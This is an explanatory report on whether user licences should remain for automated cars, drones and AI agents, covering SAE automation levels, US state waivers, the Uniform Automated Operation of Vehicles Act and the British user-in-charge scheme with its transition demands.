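# Should operator licensing end once automation does the hard part of a task?

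## What a licence does and what can replace it

An operator licence is permission from a public authority to drive a car, fly an aircraft or run another machine that can injure people. The authority grants it to an individual after proof of competence or fitness. In statutes, "operator" sometimes means an individual and sometimes a company. "User" is a clearer word for the individual who starts, supervises or rides in an automated system, and a user licence is the permission that person holds.

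The case for licensing users was obvious when a person had to do the steering, but automation has made it less clear. *Highly automated vehicles* (IIHS, 2026), a table of state laws from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lists about twenty US states where the most highly automated cars may run in ordinary service with no licensed driver aboard. The US aviation regulator has proposed allowing some drone flights without a certificated pilot, the US legal term for a licensed one. AI agents raise the same question, but they have no licensing tradition. These are AI systems that use tools and permissions to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no step-by-step direction. An agent asked to reconcile a firm's accounts, for example, opens the files, runs the programs and sends the queries. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses an agent in its own work, and the developer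 is the one that built it.

In all three fields, the dispute is about whether the user, the system's maker or the operating organisation should be responsible for safety. The operating organisation is the company that runs the automated vehicles, aircraft or agents and is accountable for their use.

### The jobs inside a licence

A driving licence covers more than driving skill, though the road test is the part people remember. The *Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the EU's newest law on driving licences, requires both a practical test of skills and behaviour and a separate theory test on subjects such as signs, rights of way and speed limits. For mopeds, the theory test alone is enough unless a member state requires more. European law therefore already treats knowing the rules and handling the vehicle as separate things.

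Licensing also checks that drivers are fit to drive. The directive sets a normal minimum age of 18 for cars and calls for a medical examination, though for ordinary cars a member state may accept a self-assessment form instead, with eyesight checked separately. The licence also shows who the driver is, and nobody may hold more than one. Finally, the state can withdraw the licence, and other member states must then refuse to issue a new one. Drivers can lose their licences for bad driving but also, as the European Union's companion directive on driving disqualifications notes, for falling below the fitness standards.

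Sobriety fits oddly into this scheme because no examination can show that an applicant will be sober on a Friday night four years later. But the state can take a licence away, and that threat does much to keep operators sober.

Automation can remove one of these jobs and leave the others in place, as it already has on a small scale with gearboxes. Under the directive, an applicant who takes the road test in an automatic receives a licence for automatics only, and needs a further test or at least seven hours of training to drive a manual. The applicant no longer has to prove the skill that the gearbox replaced, but the other requirements, such as age, eyesight and knowledge of the rules of the road, still apply. A different licence code restricts some drivers to cars with an alcohol interlock, which checks sobriety by blocking the engine until the driver passes a breath test but leaves all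 the driving to the person.

Conversely, the EU scheme for 17-year-old drivers requires a licence of someone who is not driving. A 17-year-old may drive only with a companion in the front passenger seat who is at least 24, has held a licence for more than five years, has not been disqualified in the last five, and obeys the drink and drug rules. Legislators evidently want a licensed person in the car for reasons other than operating it.

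British drone rules go furthest in separating proof of competence from responsibility. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance *Flyer IDs and Operator IDs*, a Flyer ID shows that the holder has passed a free online theory test, and even a child under 13 can earn one. An Operator ID identifies the person or organisation responsible for maintaining and managing the drone. An individual must be 18 to register for an Operator ID, so a ten-year-old who has passed the theory test still needs an adult to take responsibility for the drone.

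If automation does the hard part of a task, that is a good argument for dropping the skills test, and perhaps much of the theory test, but a poor one for having nobody's name on the record. The licence's remaining functions can be moved away from the user, though. Under Utah Code's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the automated system is legally the "operator" whenever it drives, and it needs no licence. The owner must register and insure the vehicle and report crashes. If the system runs unsafely, the state can revoke the vehicle's registration, where before it would have withdrawn a person's licence. The statute also makes the software "responsible" for obeying traffic law, but software cannot pay a fine, so the provisions on owners and registration matter more.

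### Certifying the machine, authorising the company

System certification, the approval of a machine's design or performance, can take over jobs that the user licence used to do. It takes two forms. Under type approval, which European countries use for cars, an authority examines a vehicle type against set requirements before sale, and the approval covers every car built to that type. Under self-certification, which the United States uses for cars, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and the regulator investigates afterwards if something looks wrong. Small drones in Britain also rely on a maker's declaration. The CAA's *Getting what you need to fly legally* explains that a class mark means the manufacturer has declared that the drone meets the European class standard.

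Automated driving is now getting international rules of this kind. In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes one set of technical requirements with two legal routes. Under UN Regulation 185, participating countries recognise one another's type approvals. A parallel "global technical regulation" lets each country choose between type approval and self-certification. The proposal for that second text requires makers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a full safety case, and keep monitoring their vehicles after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *ADS* (2026). Regulation 185 is not yet in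 force. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026), and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice.

Type approval checks a product before anyone is hurt, but it can only be as good as the tests the authority knows how to set. Self-certification gets products out faster but relies heavily on the maker's candour and the regulator's willingness to act after release. In the United States, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has long covered the design and performance of vehicles, while the states have covered the human driver. Either form of certification blurs that division, because once software drives, the driver's competence becomes a question of vehicle performance, and the state licensing office is no longer the obvious place to assess it.

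An authority can give a company permission to run a fleet, on evidence that it has the staff, maintenance and procedures to do so, and can suspend that permission later. This covers work that certifying a vehicle's design does not, such as cleaning sensors, installing updates properly and answering the phone when a car stops in a tunnel. Authorising companies may also bring back individual licences for some of their staff. Remote assistants, for example, give a stuck driverless vehicle advice or a new path without driving it themselves. *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), from AAMVA, the association of US and Canadian motor vehicle officials, suggests that these assistants may need specific training and credentials, up to a licence for the type of vehicle they assist.

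### The parts of the task and the SAE levels

Which of a licence's functions can be dropped depends on what "the hard part" covers, and driving has at least four parts. Control is steering, accelerating and braking. Monitoring is watching the road and working out how to respond. Fallback is taking over when the automation fails or reaches its limits, which either a person or the system itself may do. The fourth part is deciding whether to travel and where. An agent's work divides in much the same way, into carrying out the steps, checking them, recovering when they go wrong, and choosing the goal.

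The standard vocabulary for automation in cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The document's six levels sort automation by how the driving is divided between the person and the system.

| Level | Control | Monitoring | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | person | person | person |
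| 1, driver assistance | person and system share | person | person |
| 2, partial | system | person | person |
| 3, conditional | system | system | person |
| 4, high | system | system | system |
| 5, full | system | system | system |

The table has no column for choosing the destination because SAE does not count it as part of the driving task. A person or a company's dispatcher chooses the destination at every level of automation.

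Levels 4 and 5 look identical in the table but differ in their operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds, hours and other conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. A level 4 system has a limited domain, perhaps one city in dry weather. A level 5 system has no such limits, which under the Utah statute means it can drive in all conditions that a human driver could reasonably manage. When a vehicle at either level cannot continue the trip, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, without help. At level 3 the system may instead issue a transition demand, an alert for the person in the driving seat to take over within a set time.

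In line with the table, AAMVA's guidance on test vehicles keeps existing licence requirements for levels 0 to 3. A level 4 vehicle needs no licensed driver aboard while it stays inside its domain, and a level 5 vehicle never needs one.

SAE's levels are a weak basis for a legal duty. As AAMVA itself points out, the maker assigns a car's level and nobody measures it. The level records what the maker intended the system to do and sets no minimum standard of performance. It also depends on which feature is switched on, so the same car can be at level 2 on one road and level 0 on the next. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, note that SAE calls its levels "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they are categories and not a ranking, but that people still use them as a ranking. The public is even more confused. In a survey they cite, from before the first level 3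 car reached the European market, 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car. A revision may help. The international edition of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the status "to be revised".

### One journey home at levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose a woman leaves a wedding at one in the morning, well over the drink-drive limit, with forty minutes of mostly motorway between her and her bed. (If she were sober but had been awake for twenty hours, much the same would follow, except that no breath test would catch her.)

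At level 2, the car holds its lane and its distance from the car in front, possibly with the driver's hands off the wheel. The driver does everything else. SAE International, in slides on the boundary between levels 2 and 3, gives the level 2 driver the work of supervising the automation and responding to failures that the vehicle does not manage. Alcohol impairs those abilities, so the car still needs a skilled, sober driver who knows the rules. Someone who dozes off is still the driver in SAE's scheme, but is neglecting the role. The danger is that people may not feel they are still driving. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, warns that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving.

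In a level 3 car, she can stop watching the road on the motorway. But according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, she must still check that the vehicle is ready, judge when to engage the system, stay receptive to its alerts and to evident vehicle failures, take over in time, and decide whether and how to bring the car to a safe stop. A snowstorm could trigger an alert. The lanes at either end of the trip probably lie outside the system's domain, so she would have to drive those herself. The car might need nothing from her for most of the forty minutes, but she would still be unfit to sit in the driver's seat. Her licence is not much help either, because it proves only that she could drive on the day of her test, not that she can drive within seconds of an alert tonight.

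At level 4, the kind of car matters a great deal. In a driverless taxi, the wedding guest picks a destination, gets in and shuts the door. *Levels of Automation*, from the US carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a vehicle confined to a city centre that moves itself to a safe location after a malfunction. This may leave her stranded and drunk at the roadside in the small hours, but the company is responsible for getting her picked up, and she needs no driving skill.

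The case is less clear if she owns a level 4 car with a steering wheel, and AAMVA tells regulators to consider such vehicles carefully. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes trips on which a person may have to drive to maintain safety from trips on which a person may have to drive to reach the destination. Her trip could be the second kind. If the domain ends five kilometres short of her village, the car can stop safely at the boundary, and she can sleep in it or drive the rest of the way. To stay safe at that point, she only has to leave the controls alone, which a licence would not guarantee but a lock on the controls might.

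### Four positions

Lawmakers have taken four approaches to licensing users of highly automated machines. Some drop the user licence and rely on the system, as the states that let unlicensed people ride alone in driverless cars have done. Some keep the licence for as long as a person may have to take over. British law does this for the "user-in-charge", the person in position to drive while the vehicle drives itself. Some narrow the licence to the skills the user still needs. Others license the organisation that runs the machines instead of the user, as the US drone proposal would.

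## Why some laws let unlicensed people use driverless cars

People who want to drop the licence requirement for driverless cars compare a level 4 or 5 car to a taxi, whose passengers need no driving licence. The rider never steers, watches the road or takes over, so a driving test would examine skills the rider will not use. Requiring a licence would also exclude people who cannot drive, who have more to gain from the technology than people who already have a licence and a car.

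### Riders who could never pass the eye test

The National Federation of the Blind, a membership organisation of blind Americans, has made this argument to lawmakers for years. In 2017, Florida, Michigan and New York required anyone operating an automated vehicle to have a licence, and therefore to pass a vision test. "That obviously freezes us out," the Federation's spokesman Chris Danielsen told Insurance Journal (2017). Of the three states, only New York still requires a licensed driver in the car.

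The Federation has since raised its demands. The National Federation of the Blind (2019) called minimum vision rules for level 4 and 5 cars obsolete and discriminatory, and its president, Mark Riccobono (2020), told Congress that eyesight must not be a condition of a licence to operate one. Both statements left room for some kind of licence, provided blind people could get it. In the Federation's *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026), Riccobono asked for a federal ban on requiring any driving licence to hail or use a fully autonomous vehicle.

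The bill he cited in support, the US House of Representatives' *Autonomous Vehicle Accessibility Act* (2025), does less than that. It would bar states from discriminating against disabled people when issuing licences for level 4 and 5 cars. A state could apparently still require every rider to have a licence, as long as nobody was denied one because of a disability. The bill would not help a sighted fifteen-year-old, or an eighty-year-old man who gave up his licence after minor accidents. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had backed an earlier version, according to the Office of Rep. Stanton (2024), its sponsor.

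The Braille Monitor (2024), the Federation's magazine, explained that supporters of the bill worry police could stop a blind rider and charge them with driving without a licence. This seems more plausible for someone alone in the front seat of a car they own than for someone in the back of a robotaxi, where it sounds far-fetched.

Other disability groups want more than a licence waiver. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities, a coalition of national organisations, strongly supported a ban on discriminatory licensing in *Accessibility Considerations to Ensure Access and Safety for Disabled Travelers* (2025), but most of its requests to Congress concerned the vehicles. Nobody sells a purpose-built wheelchair-accessible passenger car in the United States, and converting a car can nearly double its price, so wheelchair users may have no car they can use even if the law lets them ride.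 The coalition also warned that some automated systems may not recognise people in wheelchairs on the street. Disabled people are pedestrians as well as passengers, so a law that got them into driverless cars sooner by compromising safety would leave them worse off.

### California's change of course

California first proposed the opposite rule. A 2012 state law told its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write safety rules for autonomous cars, with or without a driver inside. The California DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015) proposed that every such car carry a licensed driver who also held a special certificate for autonomous vehicles. That person would have to monitor the car at all times, be able to take control immediately, and be responsible for every traffic violation. The draft excluded cars that could run with no driver present. In effect,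 it would have given every user the duties of a level 2 driver, whatever the car could do.

Korosec (2015), in *Google Is ‘Disappointed’ With California’s New Self-Driving Cars Rules*, described California's draft rules as a tentative step towards public use of self-driving cars. Google, which was developing the kind of car the draft rules excluded, considered them a step in the wrong direction and told eWeek that it was "gravely disappointed". Chris Urmson, who ran the company's self-driving project, complained that the rules left out people who need to get around but cannot drive, according to ITS International's *California self-driving car rules ‘perplexing’* (2015). Google's obvious commercial interest in that argument does not make it wrong.

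The department said it excluded fully driverless cars because manufacturers needed more experience testing them on public roads, and it promised to deal with them in later rules. That objection would no longer apply once the testing was done. The department never claimed that a rider in such a car needs to know how to drive. It held workshops on the draft in early 2016, but by July 2026, according to IIHS, California allowed level 4 and 5 cars in ordinary service with no licensed driver aboard, and required at least $5 million of liability cover for them.

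### Twenty-two states

The July 2026 table from IIHS sorts the fifty states roughly as follows.

| Rule for the most automated cars | States |
|---|---|
| Ordinary service, no licensed driver required | 13 |
| Ordinary service, no licensed driver or operator required in the vehicle | 9 |
| Ordinary service, licensed driver aboard for the first 6 or 12 months | 2 |
| Waiver for a narrow use only, such as commercial vehicles | 2 |
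| Testing only, no licensed driver required in the vehicle | 3 |
| Testing only, licensed driver required | 5 |
| Ordinary service, licence not addressed | 2 |
| No specific law | 14 |

The first two rows cover twenty-two states, including Michigan. In Michigan, ordinary service means on-demand fleets, and the institute says only that a licence "appears" unnecessary. The difference between the rows matters for remote staff, because a state that requires no licensed driver *in the vehicle* may still require one working remotely. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, reported in November that a bill before the District of Columbia's council would let the city's regulator require remote operators to hold a driving licence.

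The fourteen states with no specific law may still require a licence. Amanda Essex of the National Conference of State Legislatures told Insurance Journal in 2017 that such states would probably apply existing law, and so require a licence by default.

### Who is driving?

Legislators disagree about who or what counts as the driver when the rider does not. Like Utah's code, Florida's § 316.85 treats the driving system as the operator whenever it is engaged, according to the January 2025 text from the legal publisher FindLaw. This settles whether the rider needs a licence, but not who pays the fines.

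Under North Carolina's § 20-401, in FindLaw's text of January 2023, the operator of a fully autonomous vehicle needs no licence while the system is engaged. The registered owner, a person or company that can pay, is responsible for moving violations. The vehicle must carry the federal certification label, be insured, be capable of obeying the state's traffic laws, and be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

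The most carefully worked-out scheme is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a model law written by lawyers whom state governments appoint. It has no legal force until a state adopts it. Under the act, the legal driver is an "automated-driving provider", normally a company, that volunteers for the role. To qualify, the company must have done substantial work developing an automated driving system, filed a safety self-assessment with NHTSA, or registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer. It must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities and that sufficient evidence shows its cars can comply with the rules of the road. The company then designates the particular cars it will answer for, and it gets the ticket if one of them speeds while driving itself. An owner cannot register an automated car that no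 provider has designated, so a car without a legal driver stays off public roads.

The act's licensing section exempts both the individual and the provider from needing a licence for a "completely automated trip". According to the drafters' commentary, the exemption applies even if the individual sits in the driver's seat and switches the car on. But the trip must run from an origin to a destination, and stopping on a motorway shoulder does not usually count as reaching one. So a wedding guest whose car can drive itself only to a point five kilometres short of her village would need to be licensed and sober, because she may have to drive the rest. She would not need a licence if a blizzard or a hardware fault stopped the car on a route it could normally finish.

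This is a better test than the SAE level because it depends on what the person may have to do. Its weakness is that someone has to know the route and the car's limits before setting off. A robotaxi company can refuse a destination outside its area, but a private owner may not learn that a destination is outside the car's area until the car reaches the boundary.

When a law gives a company the driver's legal duties, it also needs penalties that work on companies. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, reported in September that police and state governments were still working out how to penalize them. By then, Waymo cars had blocked emergency crews in Austin, and one had driven over an exploding firework in San Francisco with two passengers inside.

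### Seat belts, children and drink

In North Carolina, parents and guardians keep some duties when a child rides in a fully autonomous vehicle. They are responsible for child-restraint violations, and they may not knowingly let a child under 12 ride unless someone aged 18 or over supervises. A 12-year-old may therefore ride alone, at least four years before most children are allowed to drive. After a crash, the vehicle or its operator, rather than the passenger, must promptly contact the police and call for medical help if needed, and the vehicle must stay at the scene.

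The Uniform Law Commission chose a cleaner division, making the provider responsible for every rule of the road that would bind a human driver. Its drafters considered an early proposal from the Law Commission of England and Wales to leave child restraints and conduct after a crash to the user-in-charge. They called it thoughtful but worried that it would blur the line between the human driver's obligations and the company's. The result is a little odd where state law makes the driver responsible for strapping in a toddler, because that duty passes to a company that cannot physically do it. The company could perhaps refuse to move the car until a sensor detects a fastened belt. North Carolina's rule seems more sensible here, because it leaves the duty with somebody who can perform it.

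None of the three texts contains a special rule about seat belts for adults. The Uniform Act keeps the rest of a state's vehicle code in force, so a state that fines unbelted passengers could continue to do so.

None of the three mentions alcohol either. In Florida and under the Uniform Act, if the system or the company is the operator, a drunk passenger is not, so the usual drink-driving offence does not apply. That changes if the passenger takes the controls. Under the Uniform Act, automated operation lasts until a human deliberately ends it, and someone who ends it in order to drive becomes a driver and must be licensed and sober. The act also has an optional clause under which a child or an "incapacitated" individual does not count as attended merely because the car is driving itself. A state that adopted the clause could in principle apply it to a passenger who had passed out, though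 each state decides whether incapacitated people may ride alone.

### No driving test for the car

Dropping the user's driving test would be easier to defend if a public examiner tested the car instead, but in the United States no federal examiner does. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the Uniform Law Commission noted in 2019 that the federal standards they certified against covered brakes, lights and other conventional equipment but not automated driving. That was still true in September 2026, when the US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

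California's 2015 draft rules would have required both a licensed driver and a driving test for the car. An independent organisation would have checked that the car could perform the key manoeuvres of ordinary driving.

Requiring passengers to hold a licence would not make up for the lack of a driving test for the car, however. A licence is evidence about the passenger, not the car. It adds safety only if the passenger can notice trouble and take over in time, which is impossible in a car with no controls. The missing test is therefore a reason to test the car, and it counts against waiving the licence only where lawmakers have dropped the passenger's test without adding one for the car.

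Supporters of the waiver can point to other safeguards, such as NHTSA's power to investigate and order recalls. A recall can correct a whole fleet's software at once, while a state that suspends a license deals with only one bad driver. But recalls come after a car has already driven unsafely on public roads.

Insurance works earlier, because an insurer that has to cover $5 million, as California, Nevada and New Mexico require, has good reason to ask hard questions before the first trip. But according to the IIHS table, nine of the thirteen states that waive the licence outright require no more cover than an ordinary car needs.

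Texas, one of the nine, has dropped the licence requirement for riders but now requires something similar of operators. Since late May 2026, operators of autonomous vehicles there have needed an authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The department can amend, restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and the public can file complaints on its website. Virginia may include state supervision from the start. In August, a legislative work group there recommended a phased pilot for commercial operators under the state's motor vehicle department, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026).

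A state permit is the only one of these safeguards that can require proof before the car carries anyone, but its usefulness depends on what the state asks to see. The Uniform Act requires the company to declare that it has sufficient evidence, but the company may not have to hand that evidence over unless the state investigates.

### Federal decisions on the steering wheel

In June 2026 NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles that only an automated system will ever drive. On 9 July its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would "absolutely" consider dropping the steering-wheel requirement too, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). He argued that manual controls make no sense in a car that no human will drive. Tesla, which had started producing a two-seat car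 with no wheel or pedals, stood to benefit.

Three weeks later, on 30 July, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received federal approval to charge for rides in cars with no steering wheel, once state and local authorities also agree, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that there was "no data behind the promises".

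The dispute about user licences is largely settled for cars without manual controls, since a licensed passenger would have no way to drive them. Kansas law requires a licensed driver aboard for the first twelve months, unless the vehicle lacks manual controls.

Rules on how the software should drive are coming more slowly. In mid-July the administration was still working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The September strategy again left competency standards for later. Regulators had thus begun to remove human controls before they had a standard for the software that makes those controls unnecessary.

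Congress has two bills that would partly close the gap. The SELF DRIVE Act, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would require every maker to write a safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for the road. The maker would have to show, among other things, that the system can detect pedestrians, obey traffic law and recognise the edge of its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in). But the maker would be assessing its own system, and the government would see the safety case only on request. Cars without manual controls would have to give passengers a way to order a safe stop and get out, and the bill expects little other skill of them.

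The bill has no clause on riders' licences, although both drafts before Congress in 2023 had one, which Riccobono (2023) welcomed. It would stop states from banning the sale of a car that has a safety case, but states would keep their traffic laws and their general authority over how people operate vehicles, so New York could probably keep its licence rule. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House committee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, after one of the bill's two original sponsors withdrew her support.

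The second bill is a $580 billion package for roads, transit, rail and highway safety. Its rules on automated driving cover only commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses, and it has advanced more easily than the first. A different committee approved it by 62 to 2 in May, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite that title, the full House had not yet voted when they wrote in June. The bill would require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Anyone who drives such a truck remotely or serves as its fallback would need a proper licence, and a human would have to be aboard when it carries mainly children or certain hazardous materials. A law can therefore allow driverless trucks and still require licences for the people who may have to drive them.

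### When the owner is not a company

Most of the case for the waiver is based on robotaxis. A fleet company maintains its own cars and can take a faulty one out of service the same afternoon. The Uniform Law Commission's commentary covers both this kind of company and a carmaker that sells automated cars to individual buyers and acts as their automated-driving provider. In both cases, the rider doesn't need a licence for a completely automated trip. In the second case, though, the rider may also own the car and decide whether to fix a cracked sensor this month or next.

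The act requires that an automated vehicle "be properly maintained" but does not specify who must maintain it, as the drafters acknowledge. They expected a technically competent company to stay involved with software updates and support, whoever owned the car. If that company closes down or withdraws its designation, the state can cancel the car's registration. That is a sound safety rule, but it could leave a blind owner with a working car that nobody may use on the road.

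North Carolina's rule that the registered owner is responsible for moving violations also seems harder to justify when the owner is a private person. A robotaxi's registered owner will often be the company running the service, which can demand better software or stop using it. A family car's owner may be someone who has never driven and can neither inspect nor change the software, but who would still be responsible if it misjudged a junction. It would be fair to fine that owner for ignoring a repair warning, but it is hard to see what fining them for the software's mistake would achieve.

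The waiver is therefore easier to justify for fleets than for private cars. A state could reasonably require a private owner to prove that the car's updates are current and its sensors work, as some states already inspect brakes and emissions, without asking whether the owner can drive. Insurance rules do not always reflect the difference. Alabama requires $1 million of cover for a level 4 or 5 car operated by a commercial entity but $100,000 for a private one, so the lower minimum applies to the cars whose upkeep may depend on one person's diligence.

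## Why other laws keep the licence while a person may have to take over

The licence waiver suits trips on which nobody in the car will ever have to drive, but not trips in a car that drives itself only on motorways. The person in the driving seat has to drive that car to the motorway and home again afterwards, and may have to take over in between.

*Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend law reform, gives the fullest argument for keeping the licence in such cars. Under its proposal, the user-in-charge would not be responsible for how the car drives itself but would still have to be qualified and fit to drive. These two provisions have different reasons behind them, which is why someone who cannot be blamed for the driving could still need a licence.

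### Immune but still licensed

The immunity is based on research showing that people find it harder to watch a task passively than to do it, and that once their eyes have left the road they can do little about an imminent collision. The Law Commissions concluded that it would be unfair to tell people they may look away and then prosecute them for missing something. The user-in-charge would therefore be immune from prosecution for speeding, running a red light, or careless or dangerous driving while the system drives. The regulator would instead take the matter up with the "authorised self-driving entity", the manufacturer or developer that put the car forward for approval.

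The user would keep the duties that don't involve steering or watching the road, including insurance, roadworthiness, loading, tolls, children's seat belts and reporting a crash. The American drafters of the Uniform Act had criticised an early version of this division of duties, but the Law Commissions kept it.

The user needs a licence because they may have to drive at short notice. The Law Commissions wanted it to be an offence to act as user-in-charge while unlicensed, disqualified, over the drink or drug limit, or not wearing glasses they need. Of the 71 people and organisations that answered their question on this, 59 agreed. The wedding guest from earlier would commit the offence by sitting in the driving seat, even if the car drove faultlessly for all forty minutes.

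None of this depends on SAE levels. The Law Commissions thought the line between levels 3 and 4 too blurred for a legal rule, because the minimal risk condition that distinguishes a level 4 car can be a stop in its own lane, which some level 3 cars can also manage. They left the regulator to decide whether a car needs a user-in-charge for each feature. The same car might need one on the motorway but not while it parks itself.

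### How the car hands back control

Suppose a car on a motorway detects flooding ahead that it cannot handle, while the user-in-charge is watching a film on the built-in screen. The car issues a transition demand. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which put much of the scheme into law, requires ministers to set rules so that anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive this alert. The Law Commissions wanted vibration as well as light and sound, because about one person in six has some hearing loss and deaf people are allowed to drive cars. The screen must also switch itself off, which stops the film.

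The user then has a set time, called the transition period, to take over. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the user to get ready and take control, but does not specify a length. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorway-type roads, sets a minimum of ten seconds. At Britain's 70 mph limit, a car covers a little over 300 metres in that time. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) described ten seconds as a de facto international benchmark. It added that the draft of the newer UN regulation on automated driving set no minimum and left manufacturers to justify their own figure.

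The Law Commissions had also declined to pick a number, because the research did not support one. Some of the people they consulted doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much more than ten seconds' warning. Others wanted shorter periods in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian was at risk. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested basing the period on what users may do while the car drives itself, such as eating, texting or watching a film. A later section covers takeover experiments, which bear directly on this question. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, however long it is.

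A user who takes the wheel in the fourth second becomes the driver at that moment, which could be unfair. For example, a car might turn the wrong way into a one-way street and then hand over, leaving the user instantly guilty of an offence. The Law Commissions first suggested a defence for users who "could not have avoided" the offence, but the Bar Council and others thought this test too harsh on someone who had only just looked up. Under the Act, a user is not guilty of an offence that results from something the car did, unless their own driving afterwards fell below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

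If the user does nothing, the car must give a further alert when the period ends. The user then loses the immunity and is responsible for the driving, even without having touched the wheel. Any offence depends on what the car does next. If it parks itself safely and legally at the roadside, there is no offence. If it stops in a motorway lane, the user could be charged with stopping there unnecessarily, or with careless or even dangerous driving. A user who has had an unforeseeable heart attack should have a defence, but the law on this is confused, and in England a defendant with diabetes has had to plead insanity.

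Ministers must also set rules to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the car responds safely if the user fails to take over. If the car breaks those rules and an offence results, the user regains the immunity. But under the Act, the person claiming immunity must generally prove that the transition period had not ended, so the car's log may be important evidence. Regulation 157 requires a timestamped record of every transition demand and of each time the system starts or stops driving.

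### Sirens and burst tyres

A British user-in-charge has to respond to transition demands but does not have to watch for anything on the road. The person has more to do under other rules. Under SAE's standard, the user of a level 3 car is expected to feel a tyre burst and steer onto the shoulder. German law requires the person to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the system is outside its conditions of use, and legislators gave important road signs and bad weather as examples. French law requires the person to obey traffic officers and make way for emergency vehicles.

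The Law Commissions rejected all of these exceptions. Tyre blowouts were involved in 612 deaths in the United States in 2019, and even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard. Someone looking up from a film would probably do worse. A deaf user, or one playing loud music, would not hear sirens. A list of exceptions might also reflect what the system could not do rather than what a distracted person could, and companies might use it to blame users for the system's failures. The decision seems right, and it makes the British user's job much narrower than a driver's.

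Police directions show why a person may still have to drive. Under the Act, an officer may signal to the car itself. If the car needs a user-in-charge, it can respond by issuing a transition demand and passing on the instruction, which the user must then obey. Someone who could not drive would be unable to obey an instruction to move the car.

Utah makes a similar distinction between cars, and its licence waiver does not cover the person who has to respond to a level 3 system. A draft traffic law in China would make the carmaker responsible for violations and crashes while a level 3 system is driving (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*). That would change who is liable, but the person in the driving seat might still have to take over.

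Few private buyers have had the chance to test these rules. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, its level 3 system for motorways, in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with a level 3 motorway system for its 7 Series in 2024.

### Learners in the front, drunks in the back

A strict licence rule would keep learner drivers out of the user-in-charge's seat, because they have not yet shown that they can drive. The Law Commissions asked whether people with a provisional licence, the British learner's permit, should be allowed to act as users-in-charge if they had an approved instructor beside them and dual controls. Most respondents were in favour. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers argued that learners had no other way to get hands-on experience. The insurer Aviva pointed out that they would otherwise pass their test and be experimenting with an automated car the next day.

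The Law Commissions agreed, and compared the idea to motorway lessons, which learners have been allowed to take in dual-control cars since 2018. They thought an ordinary supervising driver might eventually be enough on slower roads, but that it was too early to decide. Aviva's point also applies to people who already have a full licence. Most of them passed a test that did not include taking over from a machine, and they will be unsupervised the first time they try it.

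The other dispute was about cars with nobody in the driving seat. Four friends leaving a pub might all climb into the back because none of them wants to be the user-in-charge while drunk. The Law Commissions proposed making it an offence to be carried in a car that needs a user-in-charge and does not have one. Of 70 respondents, 44 agreed and 6 disagreed outright, but several worried about passengers who were children, blind or asleep. Others preferred that the car not set off until its sensors detected an alert person in the driving seat. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders wanted the offence anyway, in case people found ways round the sensors.

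To protect innocent passengers, the final recommendation required prosecutors to show that a passenger knew, or ought to have known, that the car needed a user-in-charge and did not have one.

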